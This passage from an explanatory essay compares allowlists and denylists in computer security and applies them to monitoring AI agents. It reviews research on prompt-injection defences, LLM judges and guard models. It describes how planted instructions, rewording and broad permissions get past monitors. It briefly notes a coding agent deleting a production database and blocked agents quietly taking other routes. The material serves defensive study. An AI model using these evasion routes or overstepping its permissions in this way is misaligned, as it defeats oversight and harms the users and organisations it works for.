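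The German testing institute AV-TEST registers over 450,000 new malicious or potentially unwanted programs every day, according to its statistics page, *Malware*. At that rate, it takes four hours to reach the 75,000 that Ranum found absurd. AV-TEST gave the same figure in 2022, so it is better read as a floor than as a current count. More recently, the antivirus vendor Kaspersky reported an average of 500,000 malicious files a day, 7% more than in 2024, in a press release reproduced in The Daily Star's *Half a million malicious files detected per day in 2025*.

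These figures count files, and most of the files are probably variants of other malware. In 2020, AV-TEST wrote about malware being produced automatically. One well-chosen byte sequence can match thousands of variants, so a vendor needs far fewer entries than there are files, and Ranum's comparison of 75,000 with 30 makes the denylist look worse than it is. Speed is a more serious problem because, according to AV-TEST, many samples are active only briefly, and a signature that arrives after a sample has disappeared protects nobody from it.

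Vendors therefore added heuristic detection, which looks for suspicious features or behaviour instead of known code. Suppose a product gives a program 2 points for arranging to start with the computer, 3 for rewriting hundreds of documents within a minute and 3 for deleting backups, and blocks any program that scores 5 or more. New ransomware that does all three scores 8, so the product blocks it even though its code is unknown. But the product also blocks a legitimate program that starts with the computer and encrypts hundreds of the user's documents within a minute, because it scores 5. Raising the limit to 6 would allow this program but also allow ransomware that doesn't delete backups. Real products use far more features but face the same trade-off, and Cohen's proof shows that no detector can be right about every program.

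Heuristics are still a denylist, because any program that triggers none of them is allowed to run. But they describe a program's effects more than its surface form, and this seems to have helped a great deal. AVLab's *Advanced In-The-Wild Malware Test* (2026) describes one current product that uses machine learning and behavioural analysis to detect threats. In the January 2026 round, AVLab tested 12 products on 334 malware samples and reported that they blocked 100% on average. The test used malware that the testers could find, so it can't show how the products would do against an attack built for a single target. It also can't measure false blocks, because every sample was malware. Still, the score is much higher than Ranum's essay, written twenty years earlier, would lead a reader to expect.

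### Lists of approved programs

The alternative that Ranum wanted exists and is called application allowlisting or application control. It lets a computer run only the programs that its organisation has approved. As Sedgewick and colleagues note, this stops unlicensed and other unauthorised programs as well as malware, since the software can block a program without identifying what is wrong with it.

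The usual ways for an allowlist to identify programs differ in how much upkeep they need. An entry that approves everything in a folder needs almost none, but anyone who can put a file in that folder can run it. An entry that approves a publisher's digital signature keeps working when the program is updated, but it covers everything the publisher has signed, including old versions with known flaws. An entry that approves a file by its hash covers only that exact file, so every update requires a new entry.

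Some authorities consider allowlists worth the work of maintaining them. Application control is one of the measures in the Essential Eight, the Australian government's list of basic defences for organisations. Many people also use allowlisting on their phones without having heard of it. An iPhone normally runs only apps whose digital signature traces back to Apple, which can refuse or revoke them. Apple maintains the list, and the phone's owner never sees it. Allowlisting was also easier to introduce on these phones because the first owners had no older iPhone programs they expected to keep using.

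General-purpose PCs had decades of such programs. Their owners install software from anywhere, companies write their own, and programmers create new programs all day. A company also needs a longer list than Ranum's 30 programs for one machine. If 1,000 employees share 25 programs and each has 5 that nobody else uses, the company's list needs 5,025 entries. If the list identifies programs by their hashes and each program is updated once a month, somebody has to add about 60,000 entries a year. A list based on publishers would be much shorter but would permit more. Antivirus software required only a yearly payment from the owner, which Ranum put at $29.95. He complained that customers were paying someone else to list all the evil in the world so that they didn't have to list the few things they needed, but for most of them it was probably a sensible purchase.

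Approving a program also doesn't determine what it will do. A word processor can open a document that contains a small program, called a macro, and a script interpreter runs whatever script it is given. An attacker who can use such tools on a victim's computer doesn't need to bring in an unapproved program. Microsoft publishes a list of legitimate programs, many of them its own, that attackers can use to get around application control, and it recommends blocking those that an organisation doesn't need. The allowlist thus gains a denylist for the same reason that firewalls gained content inspection: harm came in through something approved, as it can through Chen and Lin's versatile commands.

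### Intrusion detection

Firewalls restrict which traffic may pass, and application control restricts which programs may start. An intrusion detection system watches what happens afterwards, on a network or inside a computer, and raises an alarm if it finds signs of an attack. It is the older technology most similar to a monitor for AI agents, and its designers developed three ways of defining what to look for. A mail server can illustrate all three.

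Signature detection uses a denylist of known attacks. For example, the system raises an alarm if an incoming message contains a byte sequence that a known attack uses to take over the mail server. This approach has the same strengths and gaps as antivirus signatures. Investigators can also check an alarm more quickly because they know which attack's signature triggered it.

Anomaly detection systems learn what is normal and flag departures from it. In 1987, Dorothy Denning set out an influential model that builds statistical profiles of how users and programs behave. If a mail server usually sends 200 messages an hour and suddenly sends 20,000, the system raises an alarm, even if the attack is new. In effect, the system builds an allowlist from past behaviour, so nobody has to maintain one by hand. But past behaviour is an imperfect guide to what should be allowed. A company announcing a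 product recall may have good reason to send 20,000 messages, and if an intruder was already active while the system was learning, the system treats the intruder's activity as normal.

Specification-based detection starts from a written description of correct behaviour. Calvin Ko and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, developed it in the 1990s for Unix programs that run with special privileges. A specification for a mail server might permit the server to read its settings, write to mailboxes and exchange mail with other servers. If the server starts a command shell, the system raises an alarm, even if the attack is new or the server has often started shells before. The specification is a human-written allowlist and the closest precedent for a written policy for an AI agent.

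Some firewalls do something similar for network protocols. Scarfone and Hoffman describe products that compare traffic with the vendor's profiles of harmless activity. These products can flag a command that arrives without the command it depends on, or a username 1,000 characters long. Network protocols have published standards, but Scarfone and Hoffman call checking traffic against them a mixed blessing. Although the standards are precise and written by experts, many legitimate products follow them almost but not completely, and an organisation usually has to let those products communicate anyway.

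These mistakes do less harm when an allowlist only raises alarms than when it blocks. In 1994 Ranum wrote a firewall product that had to alert administrators to unexpected entries in its logs. His first version listed the entries that indicated trouble. His second listed the entries he knew to be uninteresting, discarded them and reported the rest, a method he called "artificial ignorance". He writes that it worked amazingly well and turned up errors he would never have thought to look for, but he gives no figures. On a busy system, though, even a small rate of false alarms can bury the real ones, because attacks are rare among ordinary events.

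### Which of these conditions hold for AI agents

Allowlists worked well where legitimate needs were few and stable, the software could identify each item reliably, and somebody maintained the list. Agents vary greatly on all three conditions.

The shop's support agent is like the mail gateway. It does a few kinds of task, which the shop chose and which change when the shop changes its business. A coding agent is more like an employee browsing the web. Its next task may require a program or website that nobody has thought of, and an allowlist of everything it could legitimately need would permit nearly everything. Anomaly detection has a related difficulty with agents, because a developer can replace an agent's language model overnight, and what was normal for the old model may not be normal for the new one.

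Agents' actions are harder to identify than programs were. A program file has the same bytes on every computer, so a hash identifies it exactly. An agent composes each action anew, so a list of approved emails matched by exact text would almost never include the next one. Some actions, such as a refund call, are at least as easy to identify as a packet. But allowing an agent to run a script interpreter is like allowing traffic on port 80, because the label indicates very little about what will pass through. List entries for messages and scripts therefore have to describe a kind of content, and a monitor has to judge whether each new item fits.

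The work of maintaining a denylist is easier to share than the work of maintaining an allowlist. The same malware attacks everyone, so an antivirus company can write one denylist and spread the cost over millions of customers. An agent's developers can likewise write one denylist of commands that are dangerous almost anywhere. An allowlist can be shared only to the extent that people's needs are the same. Apple could write a single allowlist for all iPhones because it approves whole apps and lets owners decide how to use them. But whether an agent should refund $100 or $500 depends on the shop, so somebody at the shop has to write that entry and keep it up to date.

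Saltzer and Schroeder's argument also assumed that people notice refusals. When a firewall blocks an employee, the employee phones the administrator, but a blocked agent may try another route or leave out that part of the task. The person who assigned the task may never learn that a permission was missing. Unless the monitor records its refusals and somebody reads them, an allowlist for agents won't provide the benefit that Saltzer and Schroeder described.

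## What does it take to write a list of permissions for an agent?

The shop could write its support agent's allowlist in an afternoon, because the agent has only three jobs and the shop chose all of them. Most agents have more tools, and many receive tasks that nobody chose in advance. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of recent systems, places policy writing first in an agent's workflow, before establishing whom the agent acts for, checking its actions and tracking where its data goes. Those later stages enforce the policy as written, so they also enforce any mistakes in it.

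People can write the list by hand, learn it from the agent's past behaviour, or have a language model derive it from the user's request. They can also write formal rules that permit an action only after certain other events. Many systems combine these methods.

### Writing the list by hand

Writing an allowlist by hand requires a description of the agent's job and a list of its tools. The writer decides which tools the job requires, restricts each one's arguments (which folders, which recipients, how much money) and tries the list on ordinary work. Most of the effort goes into revision. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) notes that the security community took around five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, which restricts what each program on a Linux computer may do. *Tether*'s own policy for coding agents has 24 shared rules, plus lists of permitted hosts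 and exempt folders. Uber also refined its monitor's allowlist after a first attempt.

The people best placed to know what an agent should do often can't write enforceable rules. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reviewed 59 papers and 21 products as of April 2026. Developers and administrators wrote most of the rules that a program enforces. Ordinary users often wrote theirs in plain-language files, such as Claude Code's `CLAUDE.md`, which the agent reads and is supposed to obey. No separate program enforces these files, so nothing stops an agent that misunderstands a rule from breaking it. Ordinary users were not the intended authors in any of the 13 academic proposals for writing policies.

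Like firewall rules, a hand-written list can block things the agent needs and permit more than its author meant.

### Learning the list from behaviour

A program can also draft the list from the agent's logs, much as anomaly detection learns what is normal. *AgentGuardian* (2026) describes a system that records the agent's runs and builds a graph of the order in which the agent called its tools. The agent may later follow only the paths in this graph. The system also groups similar calls to each tool and sets limits on their arguments. For numeric arguments, it bases the limit on the largest value in the group.

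If the largest refund in the shop's logs is $80, a limit set in this way would block a refund of $95, although the shop allows refunds up to $100. More data reduces this error slowly. If refunds are independent draws from one distribution and no two are equal, the chance that the next refund is the largest so far is 1/(*n* + 1) after *n* refunds. Even after 99 refunds, the monitor has a 1% chance of blocking the next legitimate one, and every further argument and every unseen order of tools adds to that chance. The limit can also be too high. If the logs include a $400 refund that the agent made by mistake, the limit is $400, which is more than the shop allows.

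An older proposal applies a learned allowlist to effects instead of tool calls. In 2018 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, suggested "whitelisting" as a way to stop an agent from causing damage that its designers hadn't thought to forbid. The agent divides the world into objects and keeps a probability for each kind of thing that an object might be. It learns a list of acceptable changes from examples, such as videos. It receives a penalty for any other change, in proportion to the probability that moves from one kind to another. If the agent knocks over a vase, 0.9 of the probability might move from "vase" to "shards". The agent receives a penalty unless that change is on the list, even though nobody wrote a rule about vases. In Yudkowsky's story, by contrast, the programmers penalised only the harms they had already seen.

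In the comments on *Worrying about the Vase: Whitelisting*, one reader objected that the agent would have a reason to learn as little as possible. An agent that can't tell whether a distant object is a vase or a jug would be penalized for looking closer, because its beliefs would change even though the object didn't. Turner had noticed this too, but saw it as part of the separate problem of getting agents to want to learn. The same reader pointed out a loophole in some versions. If the agent is already sure that it will break the vase, it already expects the shards, so breaking the vase changes no beliefs and brings no penalty.

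The categories are also a problem because a book with its pages blacked out is still a book. The list would therefore have to cover what each object is for, and somebody would have to write down or teach almost every function. Another worry was that the agent could never use a good solution its designers hadn't foreseen. Letting it ask a person about unlisted changes would help.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, combine past behaviour with other evidence. In their system, a language model drafts rules from descriptions of the tools. Runs on ordinary tasks then reveal rules that are too strict, and runs in which an attack succeeded reveal missing conditions. Each rule refers to a fixed set of facts about an action, such as whether it sends data out or where an argument came from, and each fact has only a few possible values. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying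 a logical formula, can therefore check the whole policy before anyone uses it. It looks for a combination of facts *r* and a verdict *v* such that

*r* is possible, and the policy gives *r* the verdict *v*, and *v* breaks a safety requirement for *r*.

If the solver finds such a case, the model revises the rules; otherwise, an administrator reviews them. The solver checks the rules but not the facts they are applied to, some of which come from a language model while the agent is working. If that model wrongly labels a recipient's address as coming from the user, a correct rule will let the email through.

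Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, web page or file in the hope that an agent will obey them. They used simulated tasks from AgentDojo, which covers banking, travel, office work and the chat program Slack, and from AgentDyn, which has longer and more open-ended tasks. An agent using the model DeepSeek-v4-pro with no defence completed 76.7% of AgentDyn's ordinary tasks, and 8.6% of the attacks succeeded. A policy developed on half of AgentDyn's attack cases reduced successful attacks to 0.7%, but also reduced completed tasks to 60.0%.

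A policy developed on AgentDojo stopped every attack on AgentDyn, but the agent completed only 10.0% of the tasks. On AgentDojo, the agent completed 75.5% of tasks with the policy developed there and 22.4% with the one developed on AgentDyn. The policies blocked unfamiliar work much as they blocked attacks. A learned list therefore suits an agent whose future tasks resemble its past ones.

The model that drafts the rules also affects how many tasks the agent completes. In a version without human review, three models drafted policies from the same data. All three policies kept successful attacks at or below 0.7%, but the agent completed 53.3% of the tasks under the best and 28.3% under the worst.

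### When each request sets the scope

A fixed list is hard to write for a general-purpose agent because each new request changes what the agent should be doing. A fixed allowlist that never blocks necessary work must include every action that any task needs, so during one task it also permits actions that only other tasks need. A fixed allowlist that never permits unnecessary actions can include only those that every task needs. These two lists are nearly the same for the shop's agent. For an agent that repairs a website today and prepares a tax return tomorrow, the first list is very long and the second is almost empty.

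Security testing is an extreme example, since scanning a server may be routine work if the client owns it and a crime if someone else does. In *ScopeJudge*, Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight LLM judges could catch out-of-scope calls by security-testing agents. Seven caught almost none when given only a fixed general policy, but all eight caught between 60% and 94% when also given the user's request.

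One response is to write a new allowlist for every request. A language model reads the request, and perhaps descriptions of the tools, and lists the permissions the task should need. A monitoring program then enforces the list. If the model writes the list before the agent opens any emails or web pages, instructions planted there can't influence it. For example, if a user asks the agent to summarise a supplier's document and email the summary back, the list might permit reading that document and sending email to that user. If the document contains an instruction to send company data to another address, the agent may obey it, but the monitor will block the email.

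The simplest list of permissions contains only the names of tools. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, tested one on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, in a set-up that repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results. The list reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 14.1% to 3.1%, but also reduced the share of tasks completed from 83.7% to 73.4%. Such a list can't stop an attack that uses only the tools the task needs. In the example above, it would have to permit the email tool, which the attacker also wants to use.

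Two systems from 2025 use more detailed rules. Conseca has a language model write a policy for each task, but Palumbo and colleagues note that nothing guarantees the policy matches what the user wanted. Progent's rules cover the arguments of each call as well as the tool's name. When the rules change, a solver determines whether the change narrows or expands what the agent may do, which matters because an attacker gains from an expansion.

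Zhang and colleagues ran Progent alongside ActGov, which also limits each task to the tools and resources that the request appears to require. The ranges below cover four language models.

| | AgentDojo: tasks completed | AgentDojo: attacks succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed | AgentDyn: attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 65–88% | 3.1–6.9% | 47–77% | 3.6–11.1% |
| Progent | 39–82% | 0–0.8% | 3–22% | 1.1–2.9% |
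| ActGov | 61–76% | 0% | 43–67% | 0.4–0.7% |

Both systems stopped nearly all the attacks on AgentDojo, and Progent with the best model reduced the number of completed tasks only slightly. On AgentDyn, Progent stopped most of the useful work. Many tasks there require the agent to learn from an outside source what to act on. If a user writes "pay the attached invoice", for example, the payee and the amount appear only in the attachment. A list written from the request alone must either allow any payee and amount, which helps an attacker, or block the payment.

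The comparison favors ActGov, because its developers ran both systems and had refined its policy on half of each benchmark's attack cases with human review. With DeepSeek-v4-pro, ActGov completed 60.0% of AgentDyn's tasks and Progent completed 21.7%, but ActGov completed only 10.0% when it used the policy from AgentDojo. On AgentDojo, Progent completed 81.6% of tasks, while ActGov completed 22.4% with the policy from AgentDyn. A team that can't collect examples of its agent's future tasks should expect ActGov's results to be closer to those it got with a policy from the other benchmark.

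Some requests don't contain enough information for any model to write a good list. Wang and colleagues give the example "fix this bug", which doesn't specify which files the agent may change. "Read the file and follow its instructions" is worse, since it authorises whatever the file contains. A better model could detect the ambiguity and request clarification, but it couldn't work out an answer that only the user has.

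### Permissions that depend on earlier events

Sometimes an action is acceptable only after something else has happened. For example, a shop might want its agent to check that a parcel is missing before refunding the order. A rule that applies to each call separately can't express this requirement, because the refund call is the same whether or not the agent has checked.

FORGE, the system that Palumbo and colleagues built, records messages, tool calls and results, and which earlier events may have influenced each later one. Its rules are written in Datalog, a language from database research in which rules derive new facts from known ones. Before an action runs, FORGE derives everything that follows from the rules and the record. It blocks the action if "deny" follows, allows it if only "allow" follows, and applies the default rule if neither does.

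One of their tests used a team of agents that looks for evidence linking a type of drug to a health outcome. An agent called FDAHandler looks up drug labels in a database run by the FDA, the US medicines regulator. The policy permits this only if a supervisor has approved it in the same session. In simplified form, the rule is:

```
Allow(a) :- LooksUpFDA(a), ProposedIn(a, m), From(m, FDAHandler),
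            UserMayAccessFDA, SameSession(m, r), DependsOn(m, r), Approval(r)
```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and the commas mean "and". Here *a* is the proposed action, *m* is the message in which the agent proposed it, and *r* is an earlier tool result. A second rule counts *r* as an approval if it came from the registration tool and confirms the agent's request. A run then goes like this:

| Step | Event | What the monitor does |
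|---|---|---|
| 1 | Another agent gives FDAHandler a question, which starts a session | Records the message |
| 2 | FDAHandler tries to look up a label | Blocks it, since no *r* in this session is an approval |
| 3 | FDAHandler calls the registration tool and gets a confirmation | Records the confirmation, which counts as *r* |
| 4 | FDAHandler tries the same lookup again | Passes it, since every condition now holds |
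| 5 | A new question starts a new session, and FDAHandler tries a lookup | Blocks it, since *r* belongs to the old session |

The lookups in steps 2 and 4 are identical, so no pattern matched against the call could distinguish them. The rule also depends on the default, because it contains no prohibition. If the default allowed unlisted actions, the rule would have no effect and the lookup in step 2 would go through.

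The agents made 40 unauthorised lookups in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it, and they still answered all 15 questions correctly. FORGE increased the average run time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds, mostly because agents tried a lookup, were blocked, registered and tried again. The rule guarantees that an approval came before a lookup, but not that the supervisor had a good reason to give it.

On AgentDojo, FORGE's rules checked whether the user had asked for an action's effect and whether its target came from an acceptable source. Under these rules 0.9% of attacks succeeded, compared with 3.1% under the list of tool names. But the agent also completed fewer of its tasks, 62.5% compared with 73.4%. Under a stricter policy, which stopped the agent from doing anything consequential after it had read untrusted text, it completed only 33.2%. The more elaborate rules were safer than the simple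 list but not clearly better, and the choice between them depends on how much harm a successful attack would do.

Blocking some actions can help an agent complete more tasks. Palumbo and colleagues also enforced the written policies of a simulated airline and a simulated shop, and average success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the shop. An agent whose action was blocked got an explanation and could correct its mistake. Without the block, it might have broken the company's policy and failed the task.

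Tether, a system by Sistla and colleagues, applies rules that depend on past actions to coding agents, whose commands are harder to interpret than a database lookup. Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report to a website, copies a confidential inventory into the report file, and then runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second. It runs each command on a temporary layer over the computer's files, tracks what the command reads and writes, and holds its network requests. When data moves from one file to another, the label "sensitive" moves with it. If the policy permits all the effects, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

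Tether's test policy lets unlisted actions pass by default, but it contains allowlists, such as a list of hosts that the agent may contact during a task. It blocked all 344 attacks in the test and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 ordinary runs, or 4.7%. Fifty involved unrequested edits to protected files, some of them during software installation. Another 17 involved commands, such as a search through every file on the computer, that opened secret files whether or not the agent used their contents. Claude Code's classifier, given the same policy in writing, caught 89.2% of the attacks and wrongly stopped 3.5% of the ordinary runs.

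The perfect score covers only attacks that Tether can represent. Sistla and colleagues left out runs that used databases or background processes, and attacks where the harm lies in the meaning of what the agent writes, such as malicious code in a file it has permission to edit. They also revised the policy after testing it on recordings from the same benchmarks, so it would probably make more errors on new tasks. Their mathematical proofs also depend on assumptions. For example, the proof that no sequence of permitted actions can send secret data off the machine assumes that Tether observes every action correctly and that somebody has labelled the right files as secret.

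### How allowlists widen in use

Wool's data couldn't confirm the suspicion that allowlists loosen over time, but figures from coding agents support it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had manually created an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026. Anthropic writes that "5% allow any shell command outright, and another 43% have interpreter rules", which permit, for example, any command that starts Python. It considers interpreter rules essentially equivalent to permitting everything, and reports that "that share" is growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks.

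It is unclear from the wording whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all users, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that permits almost anything, and if they are shares of the rule-writers, about half did. In addition, 62% of users had either bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

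People also approve almost everything they are asked about. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives the 93% approval rate that Chen and Lin cite, and the later article put it at 97%. This needn't mean that users are careless, but they do reject some of what they read, including 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval.

A controlled study gives stronger evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also published the study to support replacing prompts with an automated check. Still, the decline within sessions is what one would expect if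 people stop reading the prompts.

How far a list can widen depends partly on where it starts. Wang and colleagues compared what products do before the user has configured anything:

- **Open:** Aider, a coding agent, has no sandbox and restricts nothing.
- **Partial:** Claude Code, as of April 2026, allowed common actions and asked about riskier ones.
- **Closed:** Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI restricted the agent until the user granted more.
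- **Tiered:** OpenClaw, a personal assistant, denied actions at one level but allowed the tools inside its sandbox.

Wang and colleagues attribute every public incident in their collection to open defaults, including one in July 2025 in which Replit's coding agent deleted a production database. They don't report how much use each kind of default gets, so we can't tell from the incidents how much safer a closed default is. They also found that closed defaults drift towards open ones as approvals accumulate during a session. In most products, permissions could only expand while the agent was working. Wang and colleagues name only two products with any support for narrowing permissions, Cursor and OpenClaw. Almost no product showed users how far the permissions had grown.

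In auto mode, where a classifier reviews actions in the user's place, Claude Code ignores any allow rule that it recognises as broad enough to run arbitrary code, and it does so without asking. Narrower rules still apply, and the broad ones return when the user leaves the mode. Claude Code identifies the broad rules using the built-in list in which Chen and Lin found a gap, and Anthropic concedes that any such list will be incomplete.

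## What changes when the rules are written in sentences?

A user who lets a coding agent run any command that starts Python probably means something narrower, for example that the agent may use Python to analyse the project's data. The user can state that limit in a sentence, but not in a pattern that matches only the beginning of a command. An LLM judge can then apply the sentence to commands the user has never seen.

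### One sentence in place of many patterns

Suppose the shop wants to stop its agent from sending customer data outside the company. It would need separate patterns for email attachments, text pasted into an email, uploads, chat messages, and every tool that a developer connects later. If the rules are written in sentences, it needs only one entry: "Do not send customer data outside the company." If the agent is about to paste a list of buyers into a supplier's feedback form, a judge can recognise that the sentence forbids this, even if no pattern covers that form.

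A pattern rule is a function *r*(*x*) of the action *x* alone, while a judge computes *J*(*s*, *x*, *c*), where *s* is the sentence and *c* is whatever context the monitor supplies. Whoever writes the sentence doesn't have to foresee every way of doing the harm, because the judge evaluates each action as it occurs.

The judge needs facts that the rule doesn't contain, such as which addresses belong to the company and whether a file holds customer data. If the monitor passes on only the file's name, the judge has to guess what the file contains.

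### Actions that look the same

In *AgentTrust*, Yang (2026) argues that pattern rules cannot catch some harms, however many rules people write. Yang calls a threat "lexical" if a recognisable piece of text identifies it, like a command that erases a whole disk. A threat is "semantic" if a harmless action can look the same and differ only in its destination, content, scope or purpose. For example, an agent might use the same program to send anonymous statistics to its own team or passwords to a stranger. It might also read a stored password to find out why a program is failing or to break into another system. Those two commands can be identical, so any pattern that blocks one also blocks the other.

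To test this, Yang compared pattern rules with judges on 189 actions, about half of them semantic threats. A second annotator had labelled the actions independently and mostly agreed with the original labels. For each action, the correct answer was one of four verdicts: allow, warn, block or send to a person.

| | Correct verdicts | Harmful actions allowed, with or without a warning | Harmless actions not simply allowed |
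|---|---|---|---|
| About 170 pattern rules | 48.1% | 52.9% | 22.4% |
| The same, plus new rules for cloud services | 56.1% | 33.3% | 22.4% |
| The three best judges | 83.6–85.2% | 1.1–4.6% | 0–6.9% |

Yang wrote the new rules knowing what kinds of threat to expect, but they made no difference in three of the eight categories, including databases. Yang concludes that the limit is structural. The results by category do not fully support this, because accuracy rose by 12 and 13 points in two other categories that the paper also labels semantic. Patterns also did better than judges on 630 actions of the kind that the rules' author had in mind, getting 95.4% right, compared with 91.0% for the best judge.

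Yang's argument from twins also counts against judges, because a judge can't tell apart two actions that are identical in everything it sees. The best judge got 86% of the database actions right, compared with 29% for the rules, so most of the harmful and harmless actions there probably differed in something it could read, such as where a query sent its results. When the actions themselves are identical, the judge's advantage comes from context. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a safety benchmark, keeps an agent's steps word for word and changes only the surrounding situation, so that safe behaviour becomes unsafe or the reverse. A program can use context too. FORGE told two identical database lookups apart because it had a record of the approval between them. But somebody had to write a rule about approvals first, whereas a judge can weigh circumstances that no rule mentions.

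### Clear cases and doubtful ones

The default rule still applies when the rules are written in sentences. A judge that applied the shop's three prohibitions would pass the change to another customer's delivery address, because it isn't a refund, an email or a deletion. The shop could replace all three with "Do not harm customers", which covers the address change, but then the judge would have to decide whether a blunt email or a slow refund harms a customer. Broader prohibitions miss fewer harmful actions but create more doubtful cases. A policy that just forbids anything harmful has no gaps, but it adds almost nothing to what the judge would have assumed without a policy.

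Legal philosophers have studied these doubtful cases for decades. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagines a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is less clear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart describes a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra of debatable cases", where it isn't obvious whether the words apply. In those cases, whoever applies the rule has to make a decision that the rule doesn't dictate. Hart calls this feature of rules "open texture" in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his later book *The Concept of Law*.

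Definitions can reduce this doubt but can't end it. Hart argues that rules for interpreting rules are also written in general words, so they have doubtful cases of their own. If the shop defined "customer data" as any information about an identifiable customer, it could still be unclear whether a postcode and a shoe size make a customer identifiable.

Hart also thinks that better language wouldn't be enough, because people who make rules can't foresee every case and so haven't decided what they want in all of them. The people who wrote the park rule chose quiet over cars, but they never considered a child's electric toy car, so they didn't choose between quiet and that child's fun. Someone has to make that choice when the toy car turns up. Similarly, if the shop's agent tries to send monthly sales totals by town to an outside accountant, the shop may have no intention on the matter for the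 judge to discover. The judge's verdict then sets the shop's policy, and the shop may not know this unless the judge refers the case to a person.

Pattern rules instead fix a few features in advance and apply to whatever has them. Hart grants that this makes a rule predictable, but objects that it settles future cases "in the dark". Pattern rules suit prohibitions where one feature nearly always outweighs everything else. Hart's example is killing, where the exceptions are few and simple to state. "Do not delete the live order database" is probably similar. Pattern rules are a poor fit for a ban on sending customer data outside the company, because a shop does that every day when it gives couriers an address.

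A case may clearly fit a rule's words but fall outside its purpose. Schauer recounts how Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied by asking about a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it isn't obvious that the rule should keep it out. The shop will often meet such cases. When a customer asks for a copy of her own order history, the agent's reply sends customer data outside the company, and the shop surely wants it sent. A judge that considers the rule's purpose will let the reply through, but it can also look past the words when it shouldn't.

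Permissions have the same open texture as prohibitions. A judge can stretch "help with orders" just as it can narrow "harm", and the consequences are reversed:

| | Judge reads the sentence too narrowly | Judge reads the sentence too broadly |
|---|---|---|
| **Denylist** | Miss | False block |
| **Allowlist** | False block | Miss |

A judge that tends to read rules narrowly will therefore seem lenient with a denylist and strict with an allowlist. A team that switches from one list to the other can't assume that a judge it already trusts will still err in the same direction.

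Courts narrow the doubtful area over time by following earlier decisions, and a monitor can try the same. On 98 actions from the semantic categories, Yang first had the monitor copy the verdict from the most similar earlier case. This was right about 58% of the time, roughly as good as guessing, because the most similar case was often the twin with the opposite verdict. Having the judge reason from similar cases worked better. Accuracy was 70% without any cases, 72% with a collection of the judge's own past verdicts, and 84% when the collection included only verdicts on which two judges had agreed. The sample is small, but the results fit Hart's view that following a precedent means deciding whether two cases are alike in the respects that matter.

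### The same act in other words

A judge may also change its verdict when only the description of an act changes. This is less likely with actions such as a refund call, which consists of an order number and an amount that can each be written only one way. An email, a chat message or an agent's account of what it is doing can be worded in countless ways, so the mismatch between how an action is written and what it does, which defeats patterns, could also mislead a judge.

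Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, measured this on six small open guard models, which are models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Each gives a response a safety score from 0 to 1 and calls it unsafe below 0.5. Pinneri and Louizos had a language model reword each response several times, discard rewordings that changed the meaning, and submit the rest to the guards. They then counted the responses for which at least one rewording changed the verdict:

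| Guard's score for the original response | Share with at least one changed verdict, across the six guards |
|---|---|
| Confidently unsafe (0.25 or below) | 36–75% |
| In between | 24–83% |
| Confidently safe (0.75 or above) | 0.06–0.8% |

The "at least one" figure grows with the number of rewordings, so it is a fair guide to the risk from an agent that keeps trying but greatly overstates the risk from one that words things differently by accident. Some of the changed verdicts may also have been correct, because the rewording may have changed the meaning. A small model checked the rewordings, and human raters judged only 64% of the pairs it accepted to be close in meaning, although the figure rose to 92% for its most confident answers.

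Training can make guards more consistent. Pinneri and Louizos fine-tuned six guards to give all rewordings of a response the same score, which reduced changed verdicts by 45–81% and slightly raised accuracy on a separate safety test for five of them. The results depended on the target score. When they used the average, the guards moved towards calling everything safe and became less accurate. Because a guard that always answers "safe" is perfectly consistent, consistency is of little use without a measure of accuracy.

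There is less evidence on larger general-purpose models. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on reworded responses from two safety benchmarks. On HarmBench, the judges gave the expected verdict on 71.7% of reworded responses and 68.2% of exact repeats, so rewording had no apparent harmful effect on their accuracy. On FORTRESS, they did so on 57.5% of reworded responses and 83.3% of exact repeats. Neither result is reliable, because the test used only ten original responses from each benchmark, and it remains unclear whether rewording matters much for such judges.

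A much larger and more reassuring study, *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026), tested 19 guards on 1,220 recorded steps from AgentDojo. It reworded each user request in six ways in English, such as adding typos or making it terser or more polite, and left the agent's actions unchanged. As a control, it also tested versions with only the spacing changed, to measure how often verdicts change even when the wording stays the same. Beyond this background rate, English rewording changed at most 1.4% of the verdicts of any general-purpose model, and at most 3.5% for the four guards built to judge agents.

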